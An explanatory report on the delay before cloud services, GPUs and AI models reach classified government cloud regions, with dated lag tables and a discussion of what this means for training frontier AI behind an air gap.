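# The Lag in Services, Accelerators and AI Models in Classified Cloud Regions, and What It Means for Isolated Frontier Training

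## What a classified cloud region is and how its lag can be measured

US defense and intelligence agencies do part of their secret computing in data centers that Amazon, Microsoft and other commercial cloud companies run for them. These data centers offer many of the same products as the companies' ordinary clouds, including rented servers, storage, databases and, more recently, AI models. They have no connection to the internet, and they usually get new products later than the ordinary clouds do. The delay also matters to people who work on AI security, because some proposals for protecting the most capable AI systems from theft call for training them at sites cut off from outside networks. Classified clouds are probably the closest thing today to large-scale commercial computing under that condition.

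### Regions, classification levels and the air gap

Cloud companies organize their data centers into regions. AWS (Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business) defines a region as a physical location where it clusters data centers. Inside a region, one or more data centers form an Availability Zone, and every region has several zones in separate buildings, so that a fire or power failure in one leaves the others running. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Azure Government Top Secret* (2021) repeats Microsoft's definition of a region as a set of data centers close enough together for a dedicated fast network to join them. Customers pick a region when they rent a server. Providers also release new products region by region, so the same product can have different release dates in different regions.

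The US government classifies information by the harm its release could do. Executive Order 13526 reserves Top Secret for information whose disclosure could reasonably cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security, and Secret for information whose disclosure could cause "serious damage". Other government information is mostly unclassified, though law or policy requires agencies to protect some of it, which is called controlled unclassified information. The classification level determines which computers may store or process the data, so a Secret file cannot go onto an unclassified system, however good that system's defenses are.

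The Defense Department applies the levels to cloud companies through rules set by the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA). DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) defines four Impact Levels. Level 2 covers public and other low-sensitivity data, Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, and Level 5 adds unclassified national security systems. Impact Level 6 (IL6), the highest, covers classified information up to Secret. For information above Secret, the intelligence community (the CIA, the National Security Agency and other US intelligence agencies) has its own approved cloud services.

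Two systems are air-gapped if they have no physical connection and data passes between them only by hand, according to the standard definition quoted by Josefowitz (2022) in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, an email to an internet-security working group. A classified region is air-gapped from the internet but not from every network. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* summarizes the Pentagon's requirements for Secret work. The equipment must be dedicated, housed in facilities approved for classified processing, and physically separate from any non-federal tenant, in a closed environment that connects only to SIPRNet, the department's network for Secret information. Agencies can share the equipment if software keeps them separate. Users work in the region remotely, as in any cloud, but over a classified network.

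Amazon built AWS GovCloud for sensitive but unclassified government work, so it is not a classified region, though the two are easy to confuse. AWS isolates GovCloud physically from its other regions and lets only vetted US citizens administer it. But anyone with a GovCloud account can reach its service endpoints (the network addresses at which software calls a cloud service) from the public internet. AWS also gives GovCloud customers instructions for calling AI models that run in its commercial regions, over the internet or a private link. Secret and Top Secret customers have no such route, so they can use only the models available in their own region.

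| | Commercial region | GovCloud | Classified region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Unclassified | Unclassified, including controlled information | Secret or Top Secret |
| Buildings | Ordinary data centers | Physically isolated from other regions | Dedicated equipment in facilities approved for classified work |
| Staff | The provider's general workforce | Vetted US citizens | US citizens with security clearances |
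| Network | Internet | Internet or private link | Classified government networks only |
| Accounts and endpoints | Standard | Separate credentials and endpoints; billing through a standard account | Separate credentials; endpoints on government domains |

Amazon enforces these divisions in software through partitions. AWS's *Partitions* explains that every region belongs to exactly one partition, each partition has its own system of user identities, and credentials from one do not work in another. Tools that copy data between regions cannot copy it between partitions. Amazon's code for developers, as hosted on Docs.rs, gives the isolated partitions their own internet-style domains, c2s.ic.gov and sc2s.sgov.gov.

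A classified region may replicate the commercial cloud's design quite closely and still require extra work from everyone who writes software for it. Gigamon's *GigaVUE Cloud Suite for AWS Secret Regions*, a network-monitoring vendor's guide for its customers, warns that these regions have no outbound internet access, fewer services and unfamiliar endpoint names that users must supply themselves. According to Prowler's *AWS Regions and Partitions*, Prowler, a tool that audits cloud accounts for security faults, can scan Amazon's commercial and GovCloud regions by default, but users must edit a file by hand to add each air-gapped region and its services before scanning it.

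### Which classified regions exist

Amazon's classified business began with a reported $600 million contract that the intelligence community signed in 2013. According to AWSInsider's *AWS Launches 'Secret' Cloud Region for Government Spooks* (2017), the company essentially copied its public cloud onto secured premises under that contract, for the sole use of the 17 intelligence agencies. That first Top Secret region, now called Top Secret-East, opened in 2014, and AWS calls it the first air-gapped commercial cloud accredited for classified work.

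The Secret Region followed in November 2017. Nextgov's *Classified cloud now an option for federal agencies* reported that intelligence agencies could use it through the CIA's existing contract, and that other agencies could use it if they had access to a Secret-level network and their own contract. Amazon added Top Secret-West in 2021, more than 1,000 miles from its eastern counterpart. On October 22, 2025, it opened Secret-West, which AWS (2025) describes as its second region for Secret workloads. The original Secret Region is now called Secret-East. Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Amazon extended its Secret cloud to cleared defense contractors, who had generally had to build their own classified computer rooms.

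Microsoft's Azure Government Secret began with two regions and now has three, each more than 500 miles from the others. Its Azure Government Top Secret cloud has several regions and opened on August 16, 2021, according to Washington Technology's *Microsoft touts top secret cloud as 'generally available'* (2021).

Google's counterpart is Google Distributed Cloud, whose air-gapped version runs on the customer's own premises and needs no link to Google, according to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*. It is authorized for both Secret and Top Secret work. Google Cloud's *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization* announced approval for intelligence work at both levels and for Defense Department work at Top Secret, and Palmer (2025), a Google Public Sector vice president, announced the Pentagon's IL6 approval in May 2025. Oracle also sells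 isolated government regions. Amazon and Microsoft supply most of the usable dates because they run shared regions and announce at least some of what they add to them.

### Lag as a subtraction

Lag is the time between two dates:

lag = date of availability in the classified region − date of first general availability in a commercial region

General availability is the point at which a provider releases a product to all its customers with normal support, rather than as a preview for a chosen few. A government region has reached parity when the lag is near zero across the whole catalog, so that it offers the same products as the commercial region at about the same time. Parity is a goal, and a provider can be much closer to it for some kinds of product than for others.

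It therefore helps to distinguish three lags. Service lag applies to software products such as a managed database or a firewall, whose code someone must carry across the air gap and adapt. Hardware lag applies to accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic of AI training and use, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Someone must buy, deliver and install them. Model lag applies to AI models, which need both a service to host them and chips to run on. Amazon's service for hosting AI models, Bedrock, reached Secret-East in November 2025, and its first three models arrived the same day. A model's lag there can therefore include months of waiting for Bedrock, which should not be attributed to the model.

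The measured lag for a service depends on which events mark its start and end. If a hypothetical service became generally available in a commercial region on March 1, 2023 and in a Secret region on September 1, 2024, the lag would be 550 days, or 18 months. If the provider had promoted the Secret version at a conference on May 1, 2024, a reader who mistook that for the launch would measure 14 months. If a few agencies had used the service in the Secret region since June 2024, their lag would be 15 months. Counting from a commercial preview in December 2022 to general availability in the Secret region would give 21 months.

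### Where the dates mislead

Real announcements have these same problems. Nextgov ran the headline *AWS launches second secret cloud region for defense, intel customers* in June 2025, when AWS only planned to open Secret-West by the end of the year. The region opened about four months after the headline. Microsoft's gap was longer. It announced Azure Government Top Secret in December 2020, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft announces general availability of Azure Government Top Secret*, about eight months before the cloud was generally available with its authorization. Authorization means that a government official has formally accepted a system's security risk, and agencies need it before they can use the system. Microsoft was more explicit about Azure Government Secret. Its *Announcing Azure Government Secret private preview and expansion of DoD IL5* described the first two regions as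 in private preview and "pending accreditation".

An announcement can also come after the first use. When Amazon declared its Secret cloud for contractors generally available, the defense company Northrop Grumman had already deployed classified workloads on it. Amazon did not say when that work began, so outsiders cannot tell whether the announcement came days or months later. Late announcements make the measured lag too long and early ones make it too short, with no reason to expect the errors to cancel out. It is sounder to use the date a provider declares general availability in the classified region, and to treat any single lag as accurate to within a few months.

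Opening a new region distorts the measured lag in a different way. Microsoft's *Azure Government Top Secret now generally available for US national security missions* listed more than 60 services at launch. A database that commercial customers had used since 2011 would show a lag of ten years, nearly all of it because the region did not exist yet. A fair measure of how fast a region keeps up should count only products released commercially after the region opened.

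Some items have no exact commercial equivalent. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock is now available* (2025) lists Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5, a government variant of a commercial model by the AI company Anthropic. Measuring its lag from the commercial model's date is reasonable, but assumes that the two models are similar enough to count as the same. Services pose a milder version of this problem, since a classified version may lack features of the commercial service with the same name. Amazon warns GovCloud users that services there can have different capabilities from the standard ones, and services in classified regions probably differ at least as much.

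Public announcements omit the quantity of hardware installed. The Bedrock announcement gives a date, one region and the names of the models, and refers customers elsewhere for more detail. A provider can truthfully call an accelerator available after installing a few servers, which may be plenty for an agency that wants to query a model but useless for training one. Hardware lag measured from announcements is therefore the delay until the first chips are available, while the delay until a large cluster is available could be much longer and can't be computed from public sources.

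The most serious bias comes from products that have not arrived, because providers announce only the ones that have. Suppose ten services launch commercially on the same day. Two years later, six have reached the classified region, after 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 months, and four have not. The average for the six that arrived is 11 months. But the other four have already waited 24 months each, so the average for all ten is at least 16.2 months, and that minimum rises every month they remain missing. The median is less affected. For all ten it is 15 months, regardless of when the last four arrive. However, the median can be calculated this way only if more than half the products have arrived and someone has kept a list of those that have not. Recent products also pull the average down, since a model released commercially six months ago can appear in the data only if it reached the classified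 region within six months.

How much of this anyone can correct depends on the classification level. For its Secret cloud, AWS links to a list of authorized services and a news feed, but an entry usually gives only one of the two dates needed to calculate the lag. When AWS (2025) announced Network Firewall in the Secret Region on August 8, 2025, it said that commercial regions already had the product but not since when, so the earlier date has to come from a separate announcement. The company's page on its Top Secret cloud, where AWS promises "complete physical and network isolation", has neither a service list nor a feed, and most additions at that level are not publicly announced. Microsoft publishes which Azure services its Secret authorization covers, but refers customers to their account representative to learn which are available.

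One partial substitute is the code that Amazon gives developers. A version of its library for the programming language Go, since retired by AWS, lists two regions in one isolated partition and one in another, matching the two Top Secret regions and the original Secret one. Programmers can use it to look up the services listed for each region. Successive releases of such a library could show roughly when a service first gained an address in an isolated region. However, this version has no entry for Secret-West, and an address in the code does not mean that an agency had permission to use the service.

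## How far ordinary cloud services run behind

Most of what a cloud company sells has little to do with AI. The public record of the lag is most complete for these ordinary products, such as storage, databases, security tools and servers without GPUs. It includes the two companies' lists of services approved for Secret data and Amazon's dated announcements of several standard server types reaching its Secret Region.

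### What Microsoft promised

When Microsoft announced Azure Government Top Secret in December 2020, it wrote that the new regions were "designed to provide the same capabilities as Azure (commercial)" and as its less sensitive government clouds. It presented this as part of a commitment to commercial parity "as driven by government mission requirements". Under that condition, Microsoft can leave out a service that no agency asks for without breaking the commitment.

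The promise also set no dates for the services the regions would offer. At the opening in August 2021, Microsoft said that more services were coming soon and that it was adding services to its Secret cloud in line with "mission priorities". Neither announcement mentions a contract clause requiring the company to deliver a new service within a set number of days. An agency would learn much more from such a clause than from a design goal, at least if the clause came with a penalty.

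Microsoft is more cautious now, even about Azure Government, its cloud for unclassified government work and the rough equivalent of Amazon's GovCloud. It tells customers that government authorizations "might limit the breadth of Azure services and AI available" there, and suggests commercial Azure to anyone who wants the widest choice. Sanfilippo (2024) warns in *Azure Government*, a guide for Microsoft's customers updated in August 2026, that the arrival of services there "isn't entirely predictable or assured". The classified regions are air-gapped and Azure Government is not, so the classified regions are unlikely to do better.

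### What the service counts show

Azure Government Secret offered more than 35 services when it received its IL6 authorization, according to Microsoft. That was about a third as many as the 101 the company then had at FedRAMP High, the strictest tier of the federal program that approves clouds for unclassified work.

It grew quickly after that, reaching 73 services by August 2021, when Azure Government Top Secret opened with more than 60. The closest available comparison is the 137 Azure Government services that Microsoft had at FedRAMP High in December 2020. That count was eight months old when Top Secret opened, and the commercial catalog was presumably larger, so the 2021 shares in the table below are probably slightly too high.

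Later counts cover authorized services, which may differ from the services present in a region. Microsoft's *Azure Government Secret expands DoD IL6 services, receives highest level information categorization* (2022) reports more than 60 services with IL6 authorization, although the company had counted 73 services in the same cloud ten months earlier. Either some of the 73 lacked that authorization or Microsoft had changed how it counted. In a Microsoft list updated in November 2023, 66 of 160 Azure Government services also had IL6 authorization.

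AWS's equivalent list, *DoD CC SRG*, has a row for each service and a column for each impact level. In November 2026, 79 of the 182 services had a tick for the Secret Region.

| Classified cloud | Date | Services | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Government Secret | At IL6 authorization, by December 2020 | More than 35 | 101 at FedRAMP High | About 35% |
| Azure Government Secret | August 2021 | 73 | 137 at FedRAMP High, December 2020 | 53% |
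| Azure Government Top Secret | August 2021 | More than 60 | 137 at FedRAMP High, December 2020 | About 44% |
| Azure Government Secret | November 2023 | 66 | 160 on the Azure Government list | 41% |
| AWS Secret Region | November 2026 | 79 | 182 on the Defense Department list | 43% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, but in each one the classified cloud has between a third and a half of the services on the unclassified side. There is no current figure for Top Secret, because Amazon publishes no list at that level and Microsoft provides details only on request about its authorization under ICD 503, the intelligence community's directive on approving information systems.

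Even the 43% figure for Amazon needs care, because the list covers only products with Defense Department approval. Oddly, it also shows two video services, MediaLive and MediaPackage, and a data-management service, Lake Formation, as approved for Secret data but not for any lower level, though Amazon sells all three to ordinary customers.

The list is more useful for locating the gap. Amazon has 170 services approved in its commercial US regions and 148 approved at Impact Level 5 in GovCloud, so relatively few are lost in moving to a separate government cloud. The number falls to 79 in the Secret Region. Microsoft's unclassified clouds are also close to each other, with about 196 services listed for commercial Azure and 177 for Azure Government in February 2026.

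A comparison within Azure Government suggests that the air gap does not explain the whole drop. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) in Azure Government* counts 150 services with Impact Level 5 authorization in three general government regions, but only 60 in two regions reserved for the Defense Department. All five regions are unclassified, yet the Defense Department's own regions have 40% of the services, about the same share as Azure Government Secret had in 2023.

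A small customer base may therefore explain much of the shortfall in classified clouds. The comparison is imperfect because defense agencies can also use the general government regions, so Microsoft has less reason to add services to the dedicated ones, whereas agencies with Secret data can't keep it in the general regions.

### How long standard servers took

Amazon's record of new server types is the best public evidence of how long cloud services take to reach classified regions, since counts of services show only how much is missing. Amazon rents out these servers through EC2 (Elastic Compute Cloud) in numbered generations, each with several variants.

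The I4i server type, for example, has fast built-in disks and is meant for large databases. It became generally available on April 27, 2022, according to AWS's *Introducing Amazon EC2 I4i instances* (2022). AWS (2024) announced it in the Secret Region on July 25, 2024, 820 days later. The following table gives the lag for five other types, calculated the same way. M types are for general work, C types are for heavier computation, and flex types are cheaper versions for programs that rarely need a server's full power.

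| Server type | Commercial release | Secret Region | Lag in days | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I4i | April 27, 2022 | July 25, 2024 | 820 | 27 |
| M6id | May 26, 2022 | June 19, 2025 | 1,120 | 37 |
| M7i | August 2, 2023 | June 26, 2025 | 694 | 23 |
| C7i | September 14, 2023 | July 30, 2025 | 685 | 22.5 |
| M7i-flex | August 2, 2023 | September 27, 2025 | 787 | 26 |
| C7i-flex | May 14, 2024 | September 27, 2025 | 501 | 16.5 |

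The median lag is about 24 months for the instance types that Amazon chose to announce. All of these types did arrive, so the median leaves out any that are still missing, which would raise it. The products do seem to be the same in the commercial and Secret regions. Amazon adapted its Secret announcements closely from the commercial ones. For example, AWS (2025) recommends C7i to users of the Secret region for serving advertisements.

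The delay varied between instance types. AWS's *Introducing Amazon EC2 M6id instances* (2022) came 14 months before AWS (2023) announced the commercial release of M7i, which uses a newer generation of Intel processor. Yet AWS (2025) announced M6id in the Secret Region on June 19, 2025, and AWS (2025) announced M7i there a week later. Five of the six types arrived within 100 days of one another. That looks more like a round of purchasing or approvals than five products advancing independently, though the announcements give no reason for the timing.

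C7i-flex has the shortest lag mainly because it came out late. C7i had been on sale since September 2023, according to AWS's *Introducing Amazon EC2 C7i instances* (2023). Eight months later, AWS's *Introducing Amazon EC2 C7i-flex instances* (2024) announced a cheaper version with the same generation of processor. Both flex types then reached the Secret Region on the same day. The 23-month lag for M7i is therefore a better measure of how long the processor took to arrive than the 16.5 months for C7i-flex.

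### How other regions compare

Part of this delay has nothing to do with secrecy. Amazon installs new server types in some regions before others, and the lag formula counts from the date the first commercial region gets them. M7i took four months to reach eight more commercial regions, including London, Frankfurt and Sydney, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 M7i-flex and M7i instances are now available* (2023). AWS's *Amazon EC2 I4i instances available in additional regions* (2023) announced I4i for Mumbai, Milan, Bahrain and others almost a year after its release. The regions in China, where local companies operate Amazon's cloud, got I4i after 19 months, according to AWS China (2023).

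An I4i customer in the Secret Region therefore waited 27 months, about 15 months longer than one in Milan and 8 months longer than one in Beijing. These differences are arguably better estimates of the delay caused by isolation than the full 27 months, because a small or remote region would have had to wait even without isolation.

M6id instances reached GovCloud's western region 11 months after launch, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 C6id, M6id, R6id instances are now available in additional regions* (2023), and took another 26 months to reach the Secret Region. GovCloud also has vetted staff and separate buildings, so those requirements alone can't easily explain the additional delay.

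A two-year lag usually leaves an agency one hardware generation behind. M7i had been in the Secret Region for nine weeks when AWS's *New General Purpose Amazon EC2 M8i and M8i-flex instances* (2025) announced its commercial successor. Amazon claims that the new generation performs up to 20% better than M7i, and it had earlier claimed that M7i offered up to 15% better value than the generation before. Even if every program saw those maximum gains, an agency with older ordinary servers could make up the difference by renting a few more of them. GPUs improve faster from one generation to the next, so the same delay leaves a larger performance gap.

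### What a listed service can lack

The server dates also show that counting services misses delays within a service. EC2 has one row in Amazon's list, with a tick for the Secret Region, and that row would have looked the same in May 2025, before M7i arrived, as it did in July. EC2 therefore counted as fully present while Secret customers waited almost two years for a standard server. Bedrock also has a tick, and would have it whether it offered three AI models or thirty.

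Sometimes a provider splits a service into several rows, which shows which parts lack approval. Amazon's main access-control system, IAM (Identity and Access Management), is approved for Secret data, but its Roles Anywhere extension, which gives temporary credentials to machines outside Amazon's cloud, is not. Amazon's data-preparation service, Glue, is also approved, but without DataBrew, its visual tool for cleaning data.

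Microsoft's 2023 list also included some services but left out closely related ones. Its Secret authorization covered Blob storage, which holds data as individual objects, but not Azure Files, which provides shared folders. It covered the free edition of Microsoft's identity service but not the paid editions. It included the standard SQL Database but not SQL Managed Instance, which customers use to move an existing database to the cloud with few changes.

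These rows probably show only a fraction of the differences, since most features don't get their own row. A tick could also cover a feature that nobody has yet installed in the Secret Region, because AWS treats every generally available feature of an approved service as in scope unless it specifically excludes one. It has new features reviewed at the next assessment.

Gaps of this kind can cause more trouble than a service that is plainly absent. Microsoft told agencies in 2021 that their developers could "build low and deploy high" by writing and testing software on an unclassified cloud, then moving it to a classified one. That works only if the classified cloud has everything the software relies on. A team that built on SQL Managed Instance in Azure Government in late 2023 would have had to switch to another kind of database for the Secret version, and might not have learned this from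 a catalog that listed only "Azure SQL".

The table can also overstate the lag, because a product that arrives late may arrive in a more mature form. M7i-flex and C7i-flex launched commercially in sizes up to 8xlarge. By the time they reached the Secret Region, the range extended to 16xlarge, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 C7i-flex and M7i-flex instances are now available* (2025). Secret Region customers got the larger sizes on the first day, so their lag for those sizes was shorter than the table suggests.

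### Which missing services matter

Some of the missing services would matter to almost no one. CloudFront and Global Accelerator speed up traffic for users on the public internet, and Shield protects websites from floods of hostile internet traffic, so a region with no internet connection has little use for them. Amazon's Secret list also lacks tools for mass email and text messages, call centers, billing analysis and medical records.

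Of the 103 rows without a tick for the Secret Region, seven are for internet delivery and contact with the public, four are for billing, four are for health care and six are for networks of connected devices. Removing these 21 rows as a rough correction raises the Secret Region's share from 43% to 49%. The correction is generous, because the armed forces run hospitals and own many connected devices, but about half of the remaining list is still missing.

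A service designed for the internet may still be useful on an isolated classified network, which has its own websites and distant users. Microsoft's 2023 list showed Secret approval for its content delivery network; Front Door, which directs web traffic; and IoT Hub, which manages connected devices.

Other gaps affect work that intelligence and defense agencies do. Amazon's services for translating text, transcribing speech, reading scanned documents and recognizing objects in images are all approved in GovCloud at Impact Level 5, but none is approved for Secret data. Microsoft's 2023 list also showed no Secret approval for translation, speech, computer vision or Azure Machine Learning, its service for building and training models. The language models that agencies can now use through Bedrock may fill some of these gaps.

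The missing half of Amazon's catalog matters less for training an AI model than its size suggests. Storage (S3), fast shared file systems (FSx), servers (EC2), monitoring (CloudWatch) and Amazon's own service for training models (SageMaker AI) are all approved for Secret data. The missing service most relevant to training is probably Parallel Computing Service, which sets up and runs supercomputer-style clusters. A team could schedule its jobs with EKS or Batch instead, which are both approved, if the region had enough accelerators to run them.

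## When new GPUs and other accelerators arrive

At least two accelerators reached Amazon's Secret Region faster than standard servers typically did. Customers there waited about a year for Nvidia's H100, one of the main chips for training language models at the time, and about eleven months for the smaller L4. The median wait for a standard server was two years. The GPU dates don't show when the region had enough chips for a large training run.

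### The H100 and the L4 in the Secret Region

Amazon rents out accelerators the way it rents out standard servers, as numbered types within EC2. Its P5 server, for example, contains eight H100s. Commercial customers could rent P5 servers from July 26, 2023, according to Shah (2023), in *AWS Cramming up to 20,000 Nvidia GPUs in AI Supercomputing Clusters*. The servers were available at first only in Northern Virginia and Oregon. AWS (2024) announced P5 in its Secret cloud on August 15, 2024, 386 days after the commercial launch.

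AWS offers the L4 in a server type called G6. AWS's *Announcing general availability of Amazon EC2 G6 instances* (2024) gives April 4 as the commercial release date, and AWS (2025) announced G6 in the Secret Region on February 26, 2025. The table also includes three chips that Amazon installed in GovCloud.

| Chip | Server type | Commercial release | Government region | Arrival there | Lag in days | Lag in months |
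|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | P5 | July 26, 2023 | Secret | August 15, 2024 | 386 | 12.5 |
| L4 | G6 | April 4, 2024 | Secret | February 26, 2025 | 328 | 11 |
| A100 | P4d | November 2, 2020 | GovCloud | August 17, 2022 | 653 | 21.5 |
| B200 | P6-B200 | May 15, 2025 | GovCloud (US-West) | May 6, 2026 | 356 | 11.5 |
| B300 | P6-B300 | November 18, 2025 | GovCloud (US-East) | April 14, 2026 | 147 | 5 |

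C7i-flex reached the Secret Region faster than any other standard server in Amazon's announcements, but it still took 501 days, longer than either GPU. M7i is the clearest comparison, since it came out commercially one week after P5 but reached the Secret Region more than ten months after P5 did.

The GPU server and M7i had to enter the same isolated region under the same security rules, and the GPU server was probably harder to power and cool. Isolation and security rules therefore can't explain all of M7i's two-year wait. Neither announcement gives a reason for the timing, but Amazon and its customers probably gave the GPUs priority. Agencies had an obvious reason to want GPUs once language models became useful, while an older standard server could do most of what M7i did.

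The L4 is of little use for training large models. It has 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 for an H100, and Amazon recommends it for graphics and for running trained models. A G6 server also exchanges data with other servers at up to 100 gigabits per second, compared with 3,200 for P5. The chips in a large training run constantly share their results, so a slow network keeps them waiting.

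The table therefore has only one lag for a frontier training chip in a classified region, and the H100 may not have been typical. It was scarce when it came out, and Data Center Dynamics reported that the largest cloud companies were struggling to buy enough, partly because Nvidia was giving priority to smaller companies that did not design competing chips. Amazon could not rent the P5 servers it put in the Secret Region to commercial customers. The shortage may well have lengthened the lag, but the agencies' interest in AI probably shortened it.

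P5 remained Amazon's newest Nvidia training server for only 25 days after it reached Secret customers. On September 9, 2024, AWS's *Amazon EC2 P5e instances are generally available via EC2 Capacity Blocks* (2024) announced servers with the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Servers with the B200, from Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, followed in May 2025. Amazon rates a B200 server at up to twice the performance of its best H200 server, so a region that stayed with the H100 would have fallen well behind within nine months.

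### GovCloud can be ahead of commercial regions

Accelerators can take a long time to reach even a government cloud without an air gap, such as GovCloud. The A100, the H100's predecessor, became available to commercial customers on November 2, 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon brings Nvidia's powerful A100 GPUs to its cloud* (2020). AWS (2022) announced it in GovCloud 21 months later, which is almost as long as a standard server takes to reach the Secret Region.

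The B200 took a little under a year to reach AWS GovCloud. When it became generally available in 2025, AWS offered it only in Oregon (*Amazon EC2 P6-B200 instances powered by NVIDIA B200 GPUs now generally available*, 2025). AWS (2026) announced it in GovCloud's western region in May 2026, and the eastern region got it in the first half of June, according to a GovCloud newsletter (AWS, 2026).

Commercial customers outside Oregon also had to wait for the B200, though usually not as long. It reached Northern Virginia after 69 days, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6-B200 instances are now available in US East (N. Virginia)* (2025). But when the B200 arrived in GovCloud, AWS listed only three other regions with it, all in the United States, so commercial customers who needed it in Frankfurt or Tokyo were still waiting.

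The B300, a more powerful Blackwell chip, reached GovCloud before almost any commercial region. AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6-B300 instances with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GPUs are now available* (2025) announced its release on November 18, again only in Oregon. It reached GovCloud's eastern region on April 14, 2026, according to devamazonaws' *Amazon EC2 P6-B300 instances are now available in the AWS GovCloud (US-East)* (2026), a blog's copy of Amazon's notice. The notice listed Oregon as the only other region where the chip was available.

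Northern Virginia, where Amazon had launched the H100, was the third region to get the B300. AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6-B300 instances are now available in the US East* (2026) is dated May 6 and lists GovCloud as already having the chip. By late August, Amazon had added Hyderabad, Seoul and São Paulo (AWS, 2026). Nearly every Amazon customer therefore shared most of GovCloud's five-month wait for the B300, and customers in Northern Virginia waited three weeks longer than GovCloud's.

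GovCloud's eastern region also received the newer Blackwell chip, the B300, about two months before the B200. A provider can evidently skip a chip and add it later, so a region's lag for one generation is a poor guide to its lag for the next.

The three GovCloud lags fall from 21.5 months to 11.5 and then 5. Some of this improvement is real, since Amazon delivered the B300 to GovCloud faster than it had delivered the A100, but three chips are too few to establish a trend toward parity. Also, a chip released in November 2025 could not have shown a 20-month lag by December 2026.

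These dates also don't show how much later a chip reaches a classified region than GovCloud, because none of the five chips in the table has a date for both. The M6id, a standard server, took 26 months to get from GovCloud to the Secret Region, but the H100's total lag was less than half that, so the M6id interval is probably much too long an estimate for a GPU.

### Blackwell and other newer chips

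As of early December 2026, Amazon does not appear to have announced a Blackwell GPU in any Secret or Top Secret region. It is unclear whether the H200 or Amazon's Trainium has reached them. Microsoft, Google and Oracle may have newer accelerators in their classified clouds, but it is also unclear which chips they have installed and when.

If the B200 is missing from Amazon's Secret Region, its lag there exceeds 18 months, 50% longer than the H100's. The B300 has been on commercial sale for more than a year, so its lag would already be about the same as the H100's. Both lags would keep growing until the chips arrive.

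The lack of an announcement is weak evidence that the chips are missing. Amazon announced even the three-year-old M6id in the Secret Region, so it would have little commercial reason to keep quiet about a Blackwell server. An agency could have a reason, though, because announcing a large AI system might reveal something about its work. When Amazon announced the H100 and the L4 there, it didn't say how many it had installed and told readers to contact the company for more information.

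The lack of an announcement is even less informative at the Top Secret level, because Amazon does not publicly announce most of what it adds there. Some accelerators must be in use at that level, since Microsoft runs OpenAI's GPT-4 there for intelligence agencies. The H100's arrival in the Secret Region does not show whether or when it reached Top Secret.

Amazon announced P5 and G6 for its Secret cloud before it opened Secret-West, so it is also unclear whether the newer region has them. A customer who wanted to spread a system across both regions for safety would need the same GPUs in each.

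### From one server to a training cluster

A few servers may be enough for an agency that only wants to use a language model. A P5 server has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory. A model with 400 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) takes up 400 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in one byte, so it fits on one server with room left for the text that users send it. More servers let more people use the model at once.

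Training such a model takes far more computing. When Amazon launched P5 in 2023, it offered commercial customers clusters of up to 20,000 H100s, or 2,500 servers. AWS said these clusters, which it calls UltraClusters, could reach speeds of up to 20 exaflops, or 20 billion billion calculations per second. Adam Selipsky, then head of AWS, said many customers were already training models on more than 10,000 GPUs.

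Much of Amazon's announcement for the Secret cloud closely follows the commercial one. It recommends P5 for training "increasingly complex" language models and gives the same network speed per server, but it does not mention UltraClusters or give any number of GPUs. Secret customers could use the fast network to join P5 servers for training, but how many they could join is not public.

On June 12, 2026, AWS (2026) introduced Capacity Blocks in GovCloud, letting customers reserve GPU servers for up to six months. A reservation can include one to 64 servers, so the largest has 512 GPUs. AWS suggests using these blocks for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), short training runs from scratch and sudden increases in use.

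Suppose a training run needs 10,000 GPUs for 90 days, or 900,000 GPU-days. Under this limit, the run would take 1,758 days, almost five years, on 512 GPUs of the same kind. If newer GPUs were twice as fast, it would still take about two years and five months.

The limit of 512 applies to a single reservation, and GovCloud may contain many more GPUs. Amazon's notice for the B200 in GovCloud mentions clusters of "tens of thousands of GPUs", but the same sentence appears in the commercial announcement, so it probably describes what the product can do rather than what Amazon has installed in GovCloud.

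Capacity Blocks also show a second lag, the delay until customers can reserve a cluster. Amazon sold both Blackwell chips through Capacity Blocks in Oregon from the day of their commercial release. GovCloud customers could first reserve them this way on June 12, 2026, about 13 months later for the B200 and 7 months later for the B300. For the B300, this lag is two months longer than the one in the table. Some GovCloud customers may have arranged clusters privately before then, so this lag applies only to the advertised service.

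No similar date is available for the Secret Region, so the H100's 386 days measure only the lag for the first servers there. The lag for a cluster large enough to train a frontier model could be much longer. It may not have ended, since Amazon has published nothing showing that such a cluster exists in any of its classified regions.

### Amazon's $50 billion plan

On November 24, 2025, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for the US government, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon announces $50B investment to expand AI and supercomputing capabilities* (2025). Amazon plans to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across GovCloud and the Secret and Top Secret regions, and said agencies would get both Nvidia hardware and Trainium chips.

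Data centers are often measured by the electricity they can supply, because that limits how many chips they can run. If each GPU needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, 1.3 gigawatts would run about 650,000 GPUs, more than 30 times as many as Amazon's largest H100 cluster had in 2023. This estimate is very rough, because newer chips need different amounts of power and some of the capacity will go to conventional scientific computing.

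The announcement gives one total for all three clouds, so the classified share could be anywhere from a small fraction to nearly all of it. The split matters for isolated training because a project that had to run behind an air gap could not use capacity in GovCloud.

Construction was due to begin in 2026, but MeriTalk noted that Amazon had given no locations or detailed schedule. Amazon does not appear to have announced a groundbreaking since. Washington Technology reported that Dave Levy, the vice president in charge of Amazon's public-sector business, still called the 1.3 gigawatts a goal at the company's Washington conference on June 30, 2026. Amazon's own account of the event mentions the $50 billion expansion but no progress in building it.

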